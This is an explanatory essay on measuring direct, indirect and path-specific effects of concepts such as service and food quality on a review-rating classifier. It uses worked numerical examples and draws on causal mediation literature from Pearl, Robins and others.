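# Direct, indirect and path-specific effects of concepts on a classifier

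## How one concept affects a classifier through another

A text classifier is a trained model that assigns a label or a score to a piece of writing. For example, it might predict from a restaurant review how many stars, from one to five, the diner gave. People who want to know what drives its predictions often ask about concepts, which are human-interpretable properties of the input, such as whether the service was good or whether the food was. A concept-based explanation gives each concept a number, which should be the amount by which the concept changes the output.

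*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a benchmark for testing such explanations, gives a toy example that shows why that amount is hard to determine. A four-star review reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". If the waiter were friendly and nothing else changed, the review would have five stars, so service appears to be worth one star. But a diner who had a friendly waiter and called the lobster excellent might have called it merely fine if the waiter had been rude. The rating would then fall by more than the complaint about the waiter alone would lower it, because the praise for the food would be weaker too.

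So service can affect the score through what the review says about service and through what it says about food. An explanation that counts both routes will give a larger number here than one that counts only the first, and either number can reasonably be called the effect of service.

### From the dining room to the predicted score

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly causes. For the restaurant case it looks like this:

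```
service ───────────────► review text ──► classifier ──► predicted stars
   │                          ▲
   └──► verdict on food ──────┘
```

"Food" here means the diner's opinion of the food, as expressed in the review. A waiter's manner may affect that opinion a good deal without changing the food itself.

The last step in the chain, from the classifier's input to its output, is the easy part. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) points out, for images, that concepts can affect a fixed classifier's output only through its input, and that anyone who has the model can run this step and observe the result. But nobody has the equations for the earlier step, the process that turns a street scene into a photograph or an evening out into a review.

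A structural causal model consists of a causal graph and an equation for each variable, though the equations may have to be assumed. Each equation takes as inputs the variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the graph leaves out. In the restaurant example, service depends only on noise, and the verdict on food depends on service and noise. The text depends on both concepts and on further noise, such as the diner's style and willingness to write at length. The classifier itself is the equation for the stars.

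An intervention on service replaces its equation with a chosen value and lets everything that service causes change in response. It is usually written do(S = 1), where S stands for service. Selecting the reviews in which service happened to be good is different, since those reviews may come from restaurants that are better in other ways too. In *LIBERTy*, a benchmark whose texts are written by a language model, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) intervene by changing one concept, recomputing the concepts that depend on it, and having the language model write a new text from the results. They keep every noise term at its old value, so the new text is a counterfactual, meaning the text that the same case would have produced had the concept been different.

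In the graph above, the verdict on food is a mediator between service and the stars because service affects it and it affects the stars. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither causes the other. A capable manager who hires both polite waiters and good cooks would be a confounder of service and food.

A mediator can also be inside the model. Diners form their opinion of the food before they write the review. But suppose a review describes a rude waiter and never mentions the food. The words about the waiter might still shift the model's internal representation of food quality, and so change the score. An experiment on diners would reveal nothing about this mediator.

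### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows exactly how the two routes differ. Let S be 1 when service is good and 0 when it is bad. Let F be 1 when the diner praises the food and 0 otherwise. Service is good half the time and has no confounders. The middle columns of the table give the classifier's mean predicted stars, Y(s, f), for each combination of S and F.

| | F = 0 | F = 1 | Probability that F = 1 |
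|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service (S = 0) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Good service (S = 1) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The total effect of service is the change in the average output when an intervention changes service and the mediator responds:

total effect = E[Y | do(S = 1)] − E[Y | do(S = 0)]

Here E stands for an average over cases. (The causal concept effect that gives Goyal and colleagues' paper its name has this form.) Under good service, 80% of diners praise the food and 20% do not, so the average prediction is

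0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1.

Under bad service the shares are 40% and 60%, and the average is

0.4 × 3.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1.

The total effect is 4.1 − 2.1 = 2.0 stars. Service has no confounders in this example, so comparing reviews with good and bad service would give the same answer.

We can also hold the verdict on food fixed and change only service. If the food is not praised, changing service raises the score from 1.5 to 2.5, a gain of 1.0. If the food is praised, it raises the score from 3.0 to 4.5, a gain of 1.5. Both gains are below 2.0, so any weighted average of them is too.

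We can see where the rest comes from by writing an equation for food. Each diner gets a noise value drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and praises the food if that value is below 0.4 under bad service or below 0.8 under good service. Then 40% of diners praise the food whether service is good or bad, and good service raises their scores by 1.5. Another 20% never praise the food, and good service raises their scores by 1.0. The remaining 40% praise the food only if service is good. Their scores rise by 3.0, from 1.5 to 4.5, because both concepts change. The average is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 2.0, as before.

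Other equations fit the same percentages. Good service might make a few diners like the food less, perhaps by raising their expectations, while making a larger number like it more. The total effect would still be 2.0, because it depends only on the percentages, but individual diners' gains would differ. The total also doesn't determine how much of the 2.0 comes through each route. Service adds 1.0 or 1.5 depending on the value at which food is held fixed, which is why there are several definitions of a direct effect.

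The star values in the invented example are in a realistic range. Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers edit real restaurant reviews to change one concept while leaving the others unchanged. When the edit turned service from negative to positive, the rating predicted by BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to predict stars, rose by 1.42 stars on average. For food, it rose by 1.90. Human ratings rose less for service, by 0.98 stars, and about as much for food, by 1.84. In the example, better service adds 1.0 to 1.5 stars with food fixed, and better food adds 1.5 to 2.0 with service fixed. No similar data support the example's jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in the chance of praise for the food.

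### Why a confounder calls for different treatment

Suppose an analyst has many reviews labeled for service and food, and finds exactly the pattern in the table. The same pattern could also arise if service had no influence on the verdict on food. In this case, half of all restaurants have a capable manager. Those restaurants provide good service 90% of the time, and their food earns praise 85% of the time. In the badly run half, the figures are 10% and 35%. Overall, service is still good half the time, and diners still praise the food in 80% of the reviews with good service and 40% of those with bad service.

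The gap in predicted stars between the two groups of reviews is therefore still 2.0, but it no longer correctly measures the effect of service. Ordering the waiters to be polite would not improve the cooking, so diners would praise the food 60% of the time whatever the service. The average prediction would rise from 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 to 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 3.7. The total effect of service is 1.3, and the other 0.7 of the gap is due to the manager.

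The standard remedy is adjustment, which means comparing cases that share the same value of a variable, then averaging the comparisons, weighting each value by how common it is. Among well-run restaurants, the gap between good and bad service is 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.425 stars. Among badly run ones, it is 0.65 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 1.175. The average is 1.3, which is correct. An analyst who has no information about managers can adjust for food instead, because here the manager affects the score only through service and food. This also gives 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3.

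In the original story, service does change the verdict on food. The reviews are the same, so adjusting for food still gives 1.3. But here the unadjusted figure of 2.0 was already the correct total effect, and adjusting it removes the part of the effect that passes through food. The adjusted figure measures how much service matters among reviews that agree about the food, not how much scores would rise if service improved.

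An explanation can be misleading if it doesn't account for a confounder. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell images of horizontal bars from images of vertical ones, in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer when they flipped a bar's colour, so the effect of colour on the output was zero. Yet TCAV, an earlier method that measures how sensitive an output is to a concept's direction in the network's internal activity, gave colour a score of 1.0. It had given colour a score of zero on a balanced version of the dataset. Goyal and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the correlation between colour and class.

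In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to rewrite a text with one concept changed, and use the causal graph to decide which other concepts it should hold fixed. The model should hold confounding concepts fixed and leave mediators free to change. Mediators should be held fixed only when the analyst wants the direct effect.

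That advice is sound, but it depends heavily on the graph. For restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues draw a hidden common cause behind food, service, ambiance and noise, and no arrow from service to food. This generalizes the manager's story, and given that graph they are right to hold food fixed when they measure the effect of service. If service does affect food, however, holding food fixed leaves out part of the total effect. Labels for service and food can't show which graph is right, since both fit the labels equally well, but an experiment on diners would help.

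### Does bad service change the verdict on food?

*Can a Rude Waiter Make Your Food Less Tasty?* (Lee, 2018) used four studies to examine whether poor service affects consumers' judgements of other things, and which consumers it affects. According to FIU Business' *Message for Marketers*, the first three studies surveyed 216 consumers from an online panel, and the last used undergraduates at Southern Illinois University.

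Medical Xpress' *Can a rude waiter make your food less tasty?* (2017) describes one of the scenarios. Participants imagined going to a nice restaurant 20 miles away for a special dinner. The waiter told them that the vegetarian entrée they had ordered had run out and, when they picked something else, that all the vegetarian entrées had. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The food is likely to be delicious." Those from lower social classes were more likely to disagree than those from higher classes. Lee attributes this to a holistic style of thinking, which treats the parts of an experience as connected, while an analytic style separates them.

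Lee tested that explanation directly in a further experiment, described in *Bad service can taint the taste of our food* (Mathis, 2018). Lee primed participants who placed themselves in a higher class to think holistically and those who placed themselves in a lower class to think analytically, then had everyone imagine a rude restaurant employee. The class difference disappeared.

This is evidence for an arrow from service to the verdict on food, at least among some diners, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect. The participants only imagined a meal and stated what they expected. The vegetarian scenario is also an awkward test of service, because running out of every vegetarian dish gives customers some reason to doubt the kitchen. The rude employee is a cleaner test. These accounts also compare different kinds of people who faced the same bad service. To estimate anything like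 the jump from 0.4 to 0.8, one would want to compare bad service with good.

A quasi-experiment in two medical clinics comes closer to a real intervention. One clinic trained its front-line employees in interpersonal skills. *Selective Halo Effects Arising From Improving the Interpersonal Skills of Frontline Employees* reports that the training improved customers' perceptions of those employees' service, and also of aspects of quality unrelated to the employees.

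A waiter can also affect diners' opinions of the food in either direction. *When Beauty Backfires* (Lin, Hoegg and Aquino, 2018) found across six studies that an attractive server makes good food taste better and bad food taste worse. Attractiveness is not the same as service quality, but if good service worked the same way, there would still be an arrow from service to food. The equation in the worked example, under which good service never reduces praise for the food, would then be wrong for diners served bad food.

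## Controlled direct, natural direct and natural indirect effects

In the worked example, better service raises the predicted rating by 2.0 stars if the verdict on food changes in response, and by 1.0 or 1.5 stars if it doesn't. To report a direct effect of service, we therefore have to choose where to hold the food verdict while service changes. We can hold it at one value for all diners, or at the verdict each diner would have given without the change.

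### Holding food at one value for everyone

The controlled direct effect is the change in the average output when one intervention changes the concept and another holds the mediator at a chosen value f:

controlled direct effect at f = E[Y | do(S = 1, F = f)] − E[Y | do(S = 0, F = f)]

The controlled direct effect of good service is 1.0 star if no diner praises the food and 1.5 if every diner does. The figures differ because service and food interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Praise for the food adds 0.5 stars to the effect of good service. Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, point out that there are as many controlled direct effects as the mediator has values, so service would have five if the food concept had five grades.

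An experiment can measure controlled direct effects by setting both concepts, service and food, at random. It needs no information about what diners would have thought of the food if we had not set their opinion of it. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect. Holding food fixed blocks the indirect route from service to the text, but the direct route has no concept in between that we could hold fixed to block it.

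Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2006), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, argue that it makes little sense to subtract a controlled direct effect from the total effect and call the remainder indirect, partly because the controlled direct effect can vary with the mediator's value even when the concept has no influence on the mediator. In the story of the capable manager, for example, service doesn't change the verdict on food, and its total effect is 1.3 stars. Subtracting a controlled direct effect of 1.0 would leave an indirect effect of 0.3 through a route that doesn't exist, and subtracting one of 1.5 would leave −0.2.

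The difference does answer another question. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) considers what fraction of the disease due to an exposure doctors could prevent by controlling an intermediate variable. In the restaurant example, if no review ever praised the food, good service would add 1.0 star instead of 2.0, so half of its effect would disappear. Some of that half is interaction, though, and would disappear even for diners whose opinion of the food never depended on the waiter.

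### Letting each diner keep their own verdict

Robins and Greenland (1992) wanted to separate the direct effect of an exposure from its effects through an intermediate variable. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, recount that the 1992 paper defined a "pure direct effect", the effect an exposure would have if its influence on the intermediate were blocked. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted the definition under the name "natural direct effect" and worked it out for causal graphs. Until then, graph-based methods for separating effects had covered only linear models, and Pearl's book from the year before had treated "indirect effect" as a concept without operational meaning.

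Let F(0) be the verdict on food that a diner would give after bad service, and F(1) the verdict the same diner would give after good service. The natural direct effect changes service while each diner keeps F(0):

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, F(0))] − E[Y(0, F(0))]

The natural indirect effect leaves service bad and moves only the verdict on food, to the value that good service would have given it:

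natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, F(1))] − E[Y(0, F(0))]

Pearl's way of thinking about this was to switch off a path instead of fixing a variable. Two arrows leave service in the causal graph, and we can imagine sending a different value along each. For the natural direct effect, the equation for the text receives good service and the equation for food still receives bad service:

```
service = good ────────────────────► review text ──► predicted stars

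▲
service = bad ────► verdict on food ──────┘
```

Food then varies from diner to diner as it did before the improvement. Swapping the two values gives the natural indirect effect. Two arrows and two values allow four arrangements, and the worked example gives an average prediction for each.

| | Food responds to bad service | Food responds to good service |
|---|---|---|
| Text describes bad service | 2.1 | 2.7 |
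| Text describes good service | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The ordinary averages are 2.1 stars under bad service and 4.1 under good service. If the text describes good service but only 40% of diners praise the food, the average is 0.4 × 4.5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.3. If the text describes bad service but 80% praise the food, the average is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.7. The natural direct effect of better service is therefore 3.3 − 2.1 = 1.2 stars, and the natural indirect effect is 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6 stars.

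Pearl also showed that in simple models like this one the natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled ones, with weights given by how common each mediator value was before the change:

natural direct effect = Σ [Y(1, f) − Y(0, f)] × P(F = f | S = 0) = 1.0 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2

natural indirect effect = Σ Y(0, f) × [P(F = f | S = 1) − P(F = f | S = 0)] = 1.5 × (0.2 − 0.6) + 3.0 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.6

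The sums run over the values of f. They rely on an assumption about the noise terms that matters a good deal when estimating the effects from labelled data. The weights explain why adjusting for food, which gave 1.3 in the previous section, doesn't quite give the natural direct effect. Adjustment weights the same two numbers by the share of all reviews that praise the food (60%), while the natural direct effect uses the share among reviews written after bad service (40%).

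### What Pearl wanted the definitions for

Pearl's main example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs to know the drug's controlled direct effects with and without aspirin.

The manufacturer also wants to know whether a new version of the drug that caused no headaches would still work. Setting everyone's aspirin to zero would give the wrong answer, because people also take aspirin for headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. Patients on the new version would take as much aspirin as they would without the drug, so the manufacturer needs the natural direct effect. No intervention on treatment and aspirin describes this change, because the manufacturer is altering the treatment's influence on aspirin use.

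Similar questions come up in business. A firm considering whether to hide a decision from a competitor wants to know the natural direct effect, which is how the decision would turn out without the competitor's reaction. A firm considering a bluff wants to know the natural indirect effect, which is how things would turn out if the competitor reacted to a decision the firm hadn't carried out.

Didelez and colleagues note that when all participants in a placebo trial take identical tablets, the psychological effect of thinking that one is under treatment arises in the same way in both groups. The comparison therefore excludes the path through participants' beliefs and isolates the chemical effect, without setting those beliefs to a particular level. If the drug has noticeable side effects, participants can guess which tablet they got, and the comparison no longer isolates the chemical effect.

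The review classifier's predicted ratings would rise by 1.2 stars if waiters improved and diners' opinions of the food stayed as mixed as they are after bad service. The controlled direct effects of 1.0 and 1.5 stars are for restaurants where all diners agree about the food.

### Three kinds of diner

The averages hide large differences between the three kinds of diner in the worked example.

| Kind of diner | Share | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
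|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always praises the food | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Praises it only after good service | 40% | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Never praises it | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Myoung-jae Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, calls these people always-takers, compliers and never-takers, names that come from research on who accepts a treatment when offered it. For someone who always or never praises the food, "the value it would have had" is the same whatever the waiter did, so the whole effect is direct.

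The natural direct effect is difficult to obtain for the diner whose praise for the food depends on service. This diner's review has a predicted rating of 1.5 stars after bad service and 4.5 after good service. To get the effect, we need a third review, in which the same diner reports good service but withholds praise for the food, as they would after bad service. That review would score 2.5, but this diner never withholds praise after good service. The natural direct effect is therefore a cross-world quantity, meaning one that combines values from two situations that can't both occur for the same case.

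We can't tell from an ordinary review which diners are of this kind, because someone who praised both the service and the food might have praised the food anyway.

Observing every diner twice isn't enough either. Robins and Greenland showed that, without special assumptions, direct and indirect effects can't be separated even in a randomized crossover trial, where each participant receives both exposures in turn. In the restaurant example, such a trial would show that one diner's reviews score 1.5 and 4.5, but never the 2.5 in between, so it couldn't divide the difference of 3.0 into direct and indirect parts.

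According to Robins and Richardson, we would have to observe the mediator without the exposure, return the person to their state before the experiment, and then impose the exposure together with the recorded mediator value. This is usually impossible with people, but whoever runs a simulation with known equations, such as the one behind Toker and colleagues' benchmark, can do it by reusing the noise terms from the first run.

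Sometimes an experiment can produce the mixed situation by splitting the exposure. Robins and Richardson give the example of nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. People who smoke the new cigarettes would then have a smoker's exposure to the toxins and the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers. Researchers could check any earlier estimate of the natural direct effect by running a trial of these cigarettes. Robins and Richardson also construct a case in which nicotine acts on identical receptors in the neck and the heart. The only suitable intervention they can offer in that case is a "nano-cage" around some cells in the neck.

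Service might also split into promptness and politeness. If promptness affected only the food, by getting it to the table hot, and politeness affected only what diners wrote about the waiter, then diners at a restaurant with polite, slow waiters would write the missing reviews. They would report pleasant service and judge the food as they do now. The experiments with imagined rude waiters are evidence against this split, because they suggest that rudeness alone can spoil some people's opinion of the food.

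### Why 1.2 and 0.6 do not add up to 2.0

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 1.8 stars, 0.2 less than the total effect. The shortfall comes entirely from diners whose praise depends on service. Their predicted rating rises by 1.0 if only the service changes and by 1.5 if only the verdict on food changes. If both change, it rises by 3.0, which is 0.5 more than the sum. Neither natural effect includes this extra 0.5, because each changes one thing and leaves the other at its bad-service value. These diners make up 40% of all diners, so the average shortfall is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 stars.

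We can include the interaction by making the changes one after the other. If service changes first and food follows, the average goes from 2.1 to 3.3 to 4.1. If food changes first, it goes from 2.1 to 2.7 to 4.1. This gives two decompositions that add up:

- 1.2 direct + 0.8 indirect = 2.0
- 1.4 direct + 0.6 indirect = 2.0

The 0.8 is the effect of changing the verdict on food when service is already good, and the 1.4 is the effect of changing service when food already has its good-service value. Some papers, including *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, call the 1.2 and the 0.6 "pure" natural effects and the 1.4 and the 0.8 "total" ones. A correct decomposition adds one pure effect and one total effect, either 1.2 and 0.8 or 0.6 and 1.4.

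In Pearl's statement of the same result, the total effect of a change equals its natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the opposite change. If service gets worse, so that good service is the starting point, the natural direct effect is 2.7 − 4.1 = −1.4, the natural indirect effect is 3.3 − 4.1 = −0.8, and the total effect is −2.0. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to −2.2 when service gets worse, but to 1.8 when it improves by the same amount. An explanation that reports natural effects is ambiguous unless it includes the starting value of service.

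None of this happens in a linear model without interaction. The following equation reproduces the table of star values:

Y = 1.5 + 1.0 × S + 1.5 × F + 0.5 × S × F

If we drop the last term, good service adds 1.0 star whatever the diner thinks of the food, so both controlled direct effects and the natural direct effect are 1.0. The natural indirect effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The total effect is 3.7 − 2.1 = 1.6, the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. Reversing the change only reverses the signs. Text classifiers are unlikely to be this simple. For example, another compliment can add little to a review that already scores 4.8, because the scale stops at five stars.

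A finer decomposition lists the interaction separately. Lee discusses one with four parts, which come out as follows here:

| Part of the total effect | Calculation | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Service, with no praise for the food | 2.5 − 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Interaction, where diners would praise the food anyway | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Interaction, where praise depends on service | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Verdict on food, with bad service | 0.4 × 1.5 | 0.6 |

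The two decompositions above differ only in where they place the interaction of 0.2 among diners whose praise depends on service. It is part of the indirect effect in 1.2 + 0.8 and part of the direct effect in 1.4 + 0.6. Either choice is defensible, because the interaction would vanish if service stopped affecting the verdict on food, or if it stopped affecting the text directly.

Myoung-jae Lee prefers the 1.4 + 0.6 decomposition, and prefers even more a three-part version with 1.0 direct, 0.6 indirect and 0.4 for the whole interaction. Lee argues that the interaction belongs to everyone who would have both the treatment and the mediator once treated. But Lee also shows that if treatment and control are swapped, the preferred decomposition changes to the other one. That may be acceptable in medicine, where no treatment is a natural baseline. I see no reason to use bad service rather than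 good service as the baseline, so the argument doesn't settle which decomposition to use for a review classifier.

The four parts also depend on which value of food we label zero. If F = 1 meant that the diner did not praise the food, the 1.2 would consist of a controlled effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.3, instead of 1.0 and 0.2. The natural effects would stay the same.

### Effects that cancel, and effects that need each other

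Pearl discusses a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. In *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective*, Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) consider the extreme case where the two effects cancel exactly, so the pill has no total effect on thrombosis.

The restaurant example gives the same result with different percentages. Suppose good service made diners so demanding that 80% praised the food after bad service and only 10% after good service. The average prediction would be 2.7 stars either way, so the total effect would be zero. The natural direct effect would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4, and the route through food, including the interaction, would contribute −1.4. The controlled direct effects would still be 1.0 and 1.5, since they depend only on the star values. A controlled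 direct effect is not in general part of the total effect, as *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (2004) also notes.

Pearl thought the direct effect was more useful than the total effect in the pill example because it reflects a stable biological relationship, while the total effect depends on marital status and other factors that affect a woman's chances of pregnancy. For a classifier with an interaction, this argument supports the controlled direct effects more than the natural direct effect. Changing the percentages moved the natural direct effect from 1.2 to 1.4, even though the classifier and its star values stayed the same.

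Both natural effects can also be zero when the total effect is not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone.

A classifier might label a review "recommended" when it praises both service and food, while diners praise the food if and only if the service is good. Starting from a review that praises neither, changing only the service or only the verdict on food doesn't produce the label. The natural direct and indirect effects of service are therefore both zero, even though service completely determines the label. The decompositions that add up to the total effect don't help much here, because one attributes the whole effect to the direct route and the other attributes it all to the indirect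 route through food. I would want an explanation of this classifier to report the interaction between service and food.

### When one concept entails another

So far we have assumed that we could set the two concepts separately. Suppose instead that the concepts include "ordered lobster" and "ordered seafood". No review can describe a diner who ordered lobster but no seafood, so one of the four combinations has no text and no predicted rating. The controlled direct effect of lobster with seafood held at "no" is therefore undefined. With seafood held at "yes", the effect is defined and compares ordering lobster with ordering only other seafood.

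The natural direct effect is undefined for anyone who would otherwise have ordered steak, because it would require them to order lobster while still ordering no seafood. The decomposition that changes the mediator first still works. It goes from steak to some other seafood and then to lobster, and all of these meals are possible, though it doesn't specify which other seafood to use. If each of two concepts entailed the other, there would be no intermediate step and neither decomposition would work.

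Robins and Richardson consider a related problem in medicine, where a trial can assign a treatment but people can't agree on what it would mean to set the mediator as well. Controlled and natural direct effects are then ill-defined, but the effect of the treatment is still well-defined for people whose mediator it wouldn't change. In the worked example, these are the diners who always praise the food, with an effect of 1.5, and those who never do, with an effect of 1.0. In the lobster example, they are people who would have ordered seafood anyway.

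But nobody can identify these people from the data, and there are none if the treatment changes everyone's mediator. Robins and Richardson add that the troublesome mediator is often a crude version of a more detailed variable that one could sensibly set, and they prefer to define direct effects with that variable. For concepts, the simplest fix is probably to merge the two into one, such as the main dish, whose values include lobster, prawns and steak. Lobster doesn't cause seafood, so an arrow between them doesn't belong in a causal graph.

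### How the list of mediators changes the direct effect

Some concepts affect the output only through other concepts. Quality of management is one of them in the version of the example where managers influence both service and food, and service doesn't influence food. The average prediction is about 4.1 stars for well-run restaurants and 2.1 for badly run ones. The total effect of good management, calculated from the unrounded averages, is 1.9 stars.

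Suppose that the list of mediators contains only service. Better management raises the share of diners who praise the food from 35% to 85%. This adds 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 stars where service is bad and 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 stars where service is good. Badly run restaurants provide good service 10% of the time, so the natural direct effect is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.0, or about 0.8 stars. If we add food to the list and hold both concepts at the values they would have had under bad management, the direct effect is zero.

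Management has a direct effect of 0.8 if food is not listed as a mediator and zero if it is, even though the restaurants, the reviews and the classifier are the same in both cases. Adding a mediator to the list can also make a direct effect larger, if the effect through that mediator opposes the rest of the effect, as the effect through pregnancy does in the pill example.

Pearl's definitions count every variable between the concept and the output as a mediator. Didelez and colleagues object that, taken literally, this would make the direct effect always zero, since there is always some variable in between. This is certainly true of a text classifier if the text counts as a mediator, because every concept reaches the output through the text.

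They recommend speaking of a direct effect "in relation to" the chosen mediators. In the worked example, the 1.2 stars are a direct effect of service in relation to the verdict on food. This figure includes any effect service has through the diner's mood, the length of the review or another concept that isn't on the list.

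## Estimating natural effects from labelled data

Suppose an analyst has restaurant reviews, labels for service and food, and the classifier's predicted stars. The analyst doesn't have edited versions showing how the reviews would have read after a different evening, and doesn't know the equations behind the diners' opinions. If service has no confounders, the analyst can compute the average predictions after bad service (2.1 stars) and good service (4.1 stars) directly from the data. The mixed average of 3.3 stars can't be computed directly, because it is for diners who report good service but judge the food as they would have after bad service, and some of those reviews don't exist.

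### The mediation formula

Pearl's solution was to use other diners' reviews in place of the missing ones. Some diners did report good service without praising the food, and their reviews average 2.5 stars. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, prove the resulting mediation formula in steps that look like this for the restaurant example:

```
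E[Y(1, F(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, f) | F(0) = f] × P(F(0) = f)
              = Σ E[Y(1, f)] × P(F(0) = f)
              = Σ E[Y | S = 1, F = f] × P(F = f | S = 0)
```

In the first line, we group diners by the verdict they would give on the food after bad service. In the second, we assume that this verdict is independent of the score once we set both the service and the actual verdict on the food ourselves. For instance, if every diner had good service and praised the food, those who would have praised it even after bad service must have the same average score as the rest. In the third, we replace the hypothetical averages with averages from the data, assuming there are no unmeasured confounders.

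The last line contains only quantities that the analyst can observe:

0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 4.5 = 3.3

Subtracting 2.1 gives a natural direct effect of 1.2. Exchanging good and bad service in the formula gives the other mixed average, 2.7. The natural indirect effect is therefore 0.6.

These estimates can rely heavily on a small part of the data. Only one review in ten combines good service with no praise for the food, but those reviews supply 60% of the weight in the 3.3 figure. Without any such reviews, the analyst would have to use a statistical model to extrapolate.

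### Confounders of the verdict and the score

Even estimating a total effect requires the analyst to measure the confounders of service and the stars, such as a capable manager who hires both polite waiters and good cooks. An analyst who overlooked managers would still get a direct effect of 1.2 and an indirect effect of 0.6 from the mediation formula, since the reviews show the same pattern. The correct direct effect here is 1.3, and the indirect effect is zero because service doesn't influence the verdict on food. The analyst can get the correct figures by applying the formula separately to well-run and badly run restaurants and then averaging the results.

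Assigning service at random would also solve the problem with managers. But diners would still form their own opinions of the food, so anything that affects both those opinions and the score would still be a problem. Suppose half of diners are cheerful, and their warm wording adds 1.2 stars to any review. After bad service, 60% of cheerful diners and 20% of the others praise the food. After good service, all the cheerful diners and 60% of the others do. Without the warm wording, reviews score 1.1 stars for bad service and no praise of the food, 2.1 for bad service and praise, 2.5 for good service and no praise, and 3.75 for good service and praise.

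The averages in the data are then the same as in the worked example, so the formula again gives a natural direct effect of 1.2 and a natural indirect effect of 0.6. The true values are 1.5 and 0.4. Part of the apparent effect of praising the food is the effect of being the kind of diner who praises things. The analyst could correct this with labels for cheerfulness.

Labels don't solve the problem if the concept itself causes the confounder. A rude waiter can put a diner in a bad mood, which then affects both the verdict on food and the wording of the whole review. The missing review would need the wording of a diner in the mood that good service produces, and the verdict of the same diner in the mood that bad service produces. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that the same background noise shapes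 both moods. The two are therefore related, and data that show each diner in only one of them can't reveal how. (In work on path-specific effects, a variable like mood is a "recanting witness".)

The natural effects can still be estimated in some cases, such as when all the equations are linear or when a diner's mood after good service is an exact function of their mood after bad service. The analyst could also add mood to the list of mediators, but the direct effect would then exclude any effect service has through mood.

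### What querying the classifier settles

The step from review to stars needs no assumptions, because the analyst can run the classifier on any text. An analyst who suspects that cheerful wording raises the score can test this by writing a cheerful review and running the classifier on it.

The classifier can also score the missing review once someone supplies it, perhaps by editing a real one, but we can't use it to find out what that diner would have written or whether cheerful diners praise the food more often.

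According to Andrews and Didelez, checking the assumption in the second line of the derivation would require a crossover trial in which the first condition has no lasting effect on the participant. A classifier with no memory would meet this requirement, but the trial would have to be run on the diner, who might remember the first condition.

### Cross-world independence

That assumption, known as cross-world independence, is that the score a diner would get with service and food set to chosen values is independent of the verdict the diner would have given under the opposite service. It holds if the noise terms for the verdict and the text are independent, as they are in Pearl's causal models when the graph has no hidden confounders. Robins's weaker models require independence only within a single situation, and under those models the data don't determine the natural effects.

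This difference can matter in practice, as Robins and colleagues illustrate with two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can itself damage some patients' eyes. One is a randomized trial that provides a clinic to treat this side effect. The other is an observational study with no clinic, in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. This inclination affects who takes the drug in the observational study and who uses the clinic in the trial, but it never affects both in the same study.

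So within either study, the inclination never affects both whether patients take the drug and how well they see. But the natural direct effect of being in the trial concerns people who have a clinic and still choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Their inclination affects both, so the mediation formula generally gives the wrong answer.

Andrews and Didelez construct a similar case with a genetic marker that slows people's walking if they don't have knee surgery and worsens their scars if they do. In a restaurant version, the trait could be touchiness. Touchy diners might judge the food more harshly after rude service, and might write unusually warm reviews after good service out of relief. If touchiness had no other effects, it couldn't be detected by looking at either situation alone.

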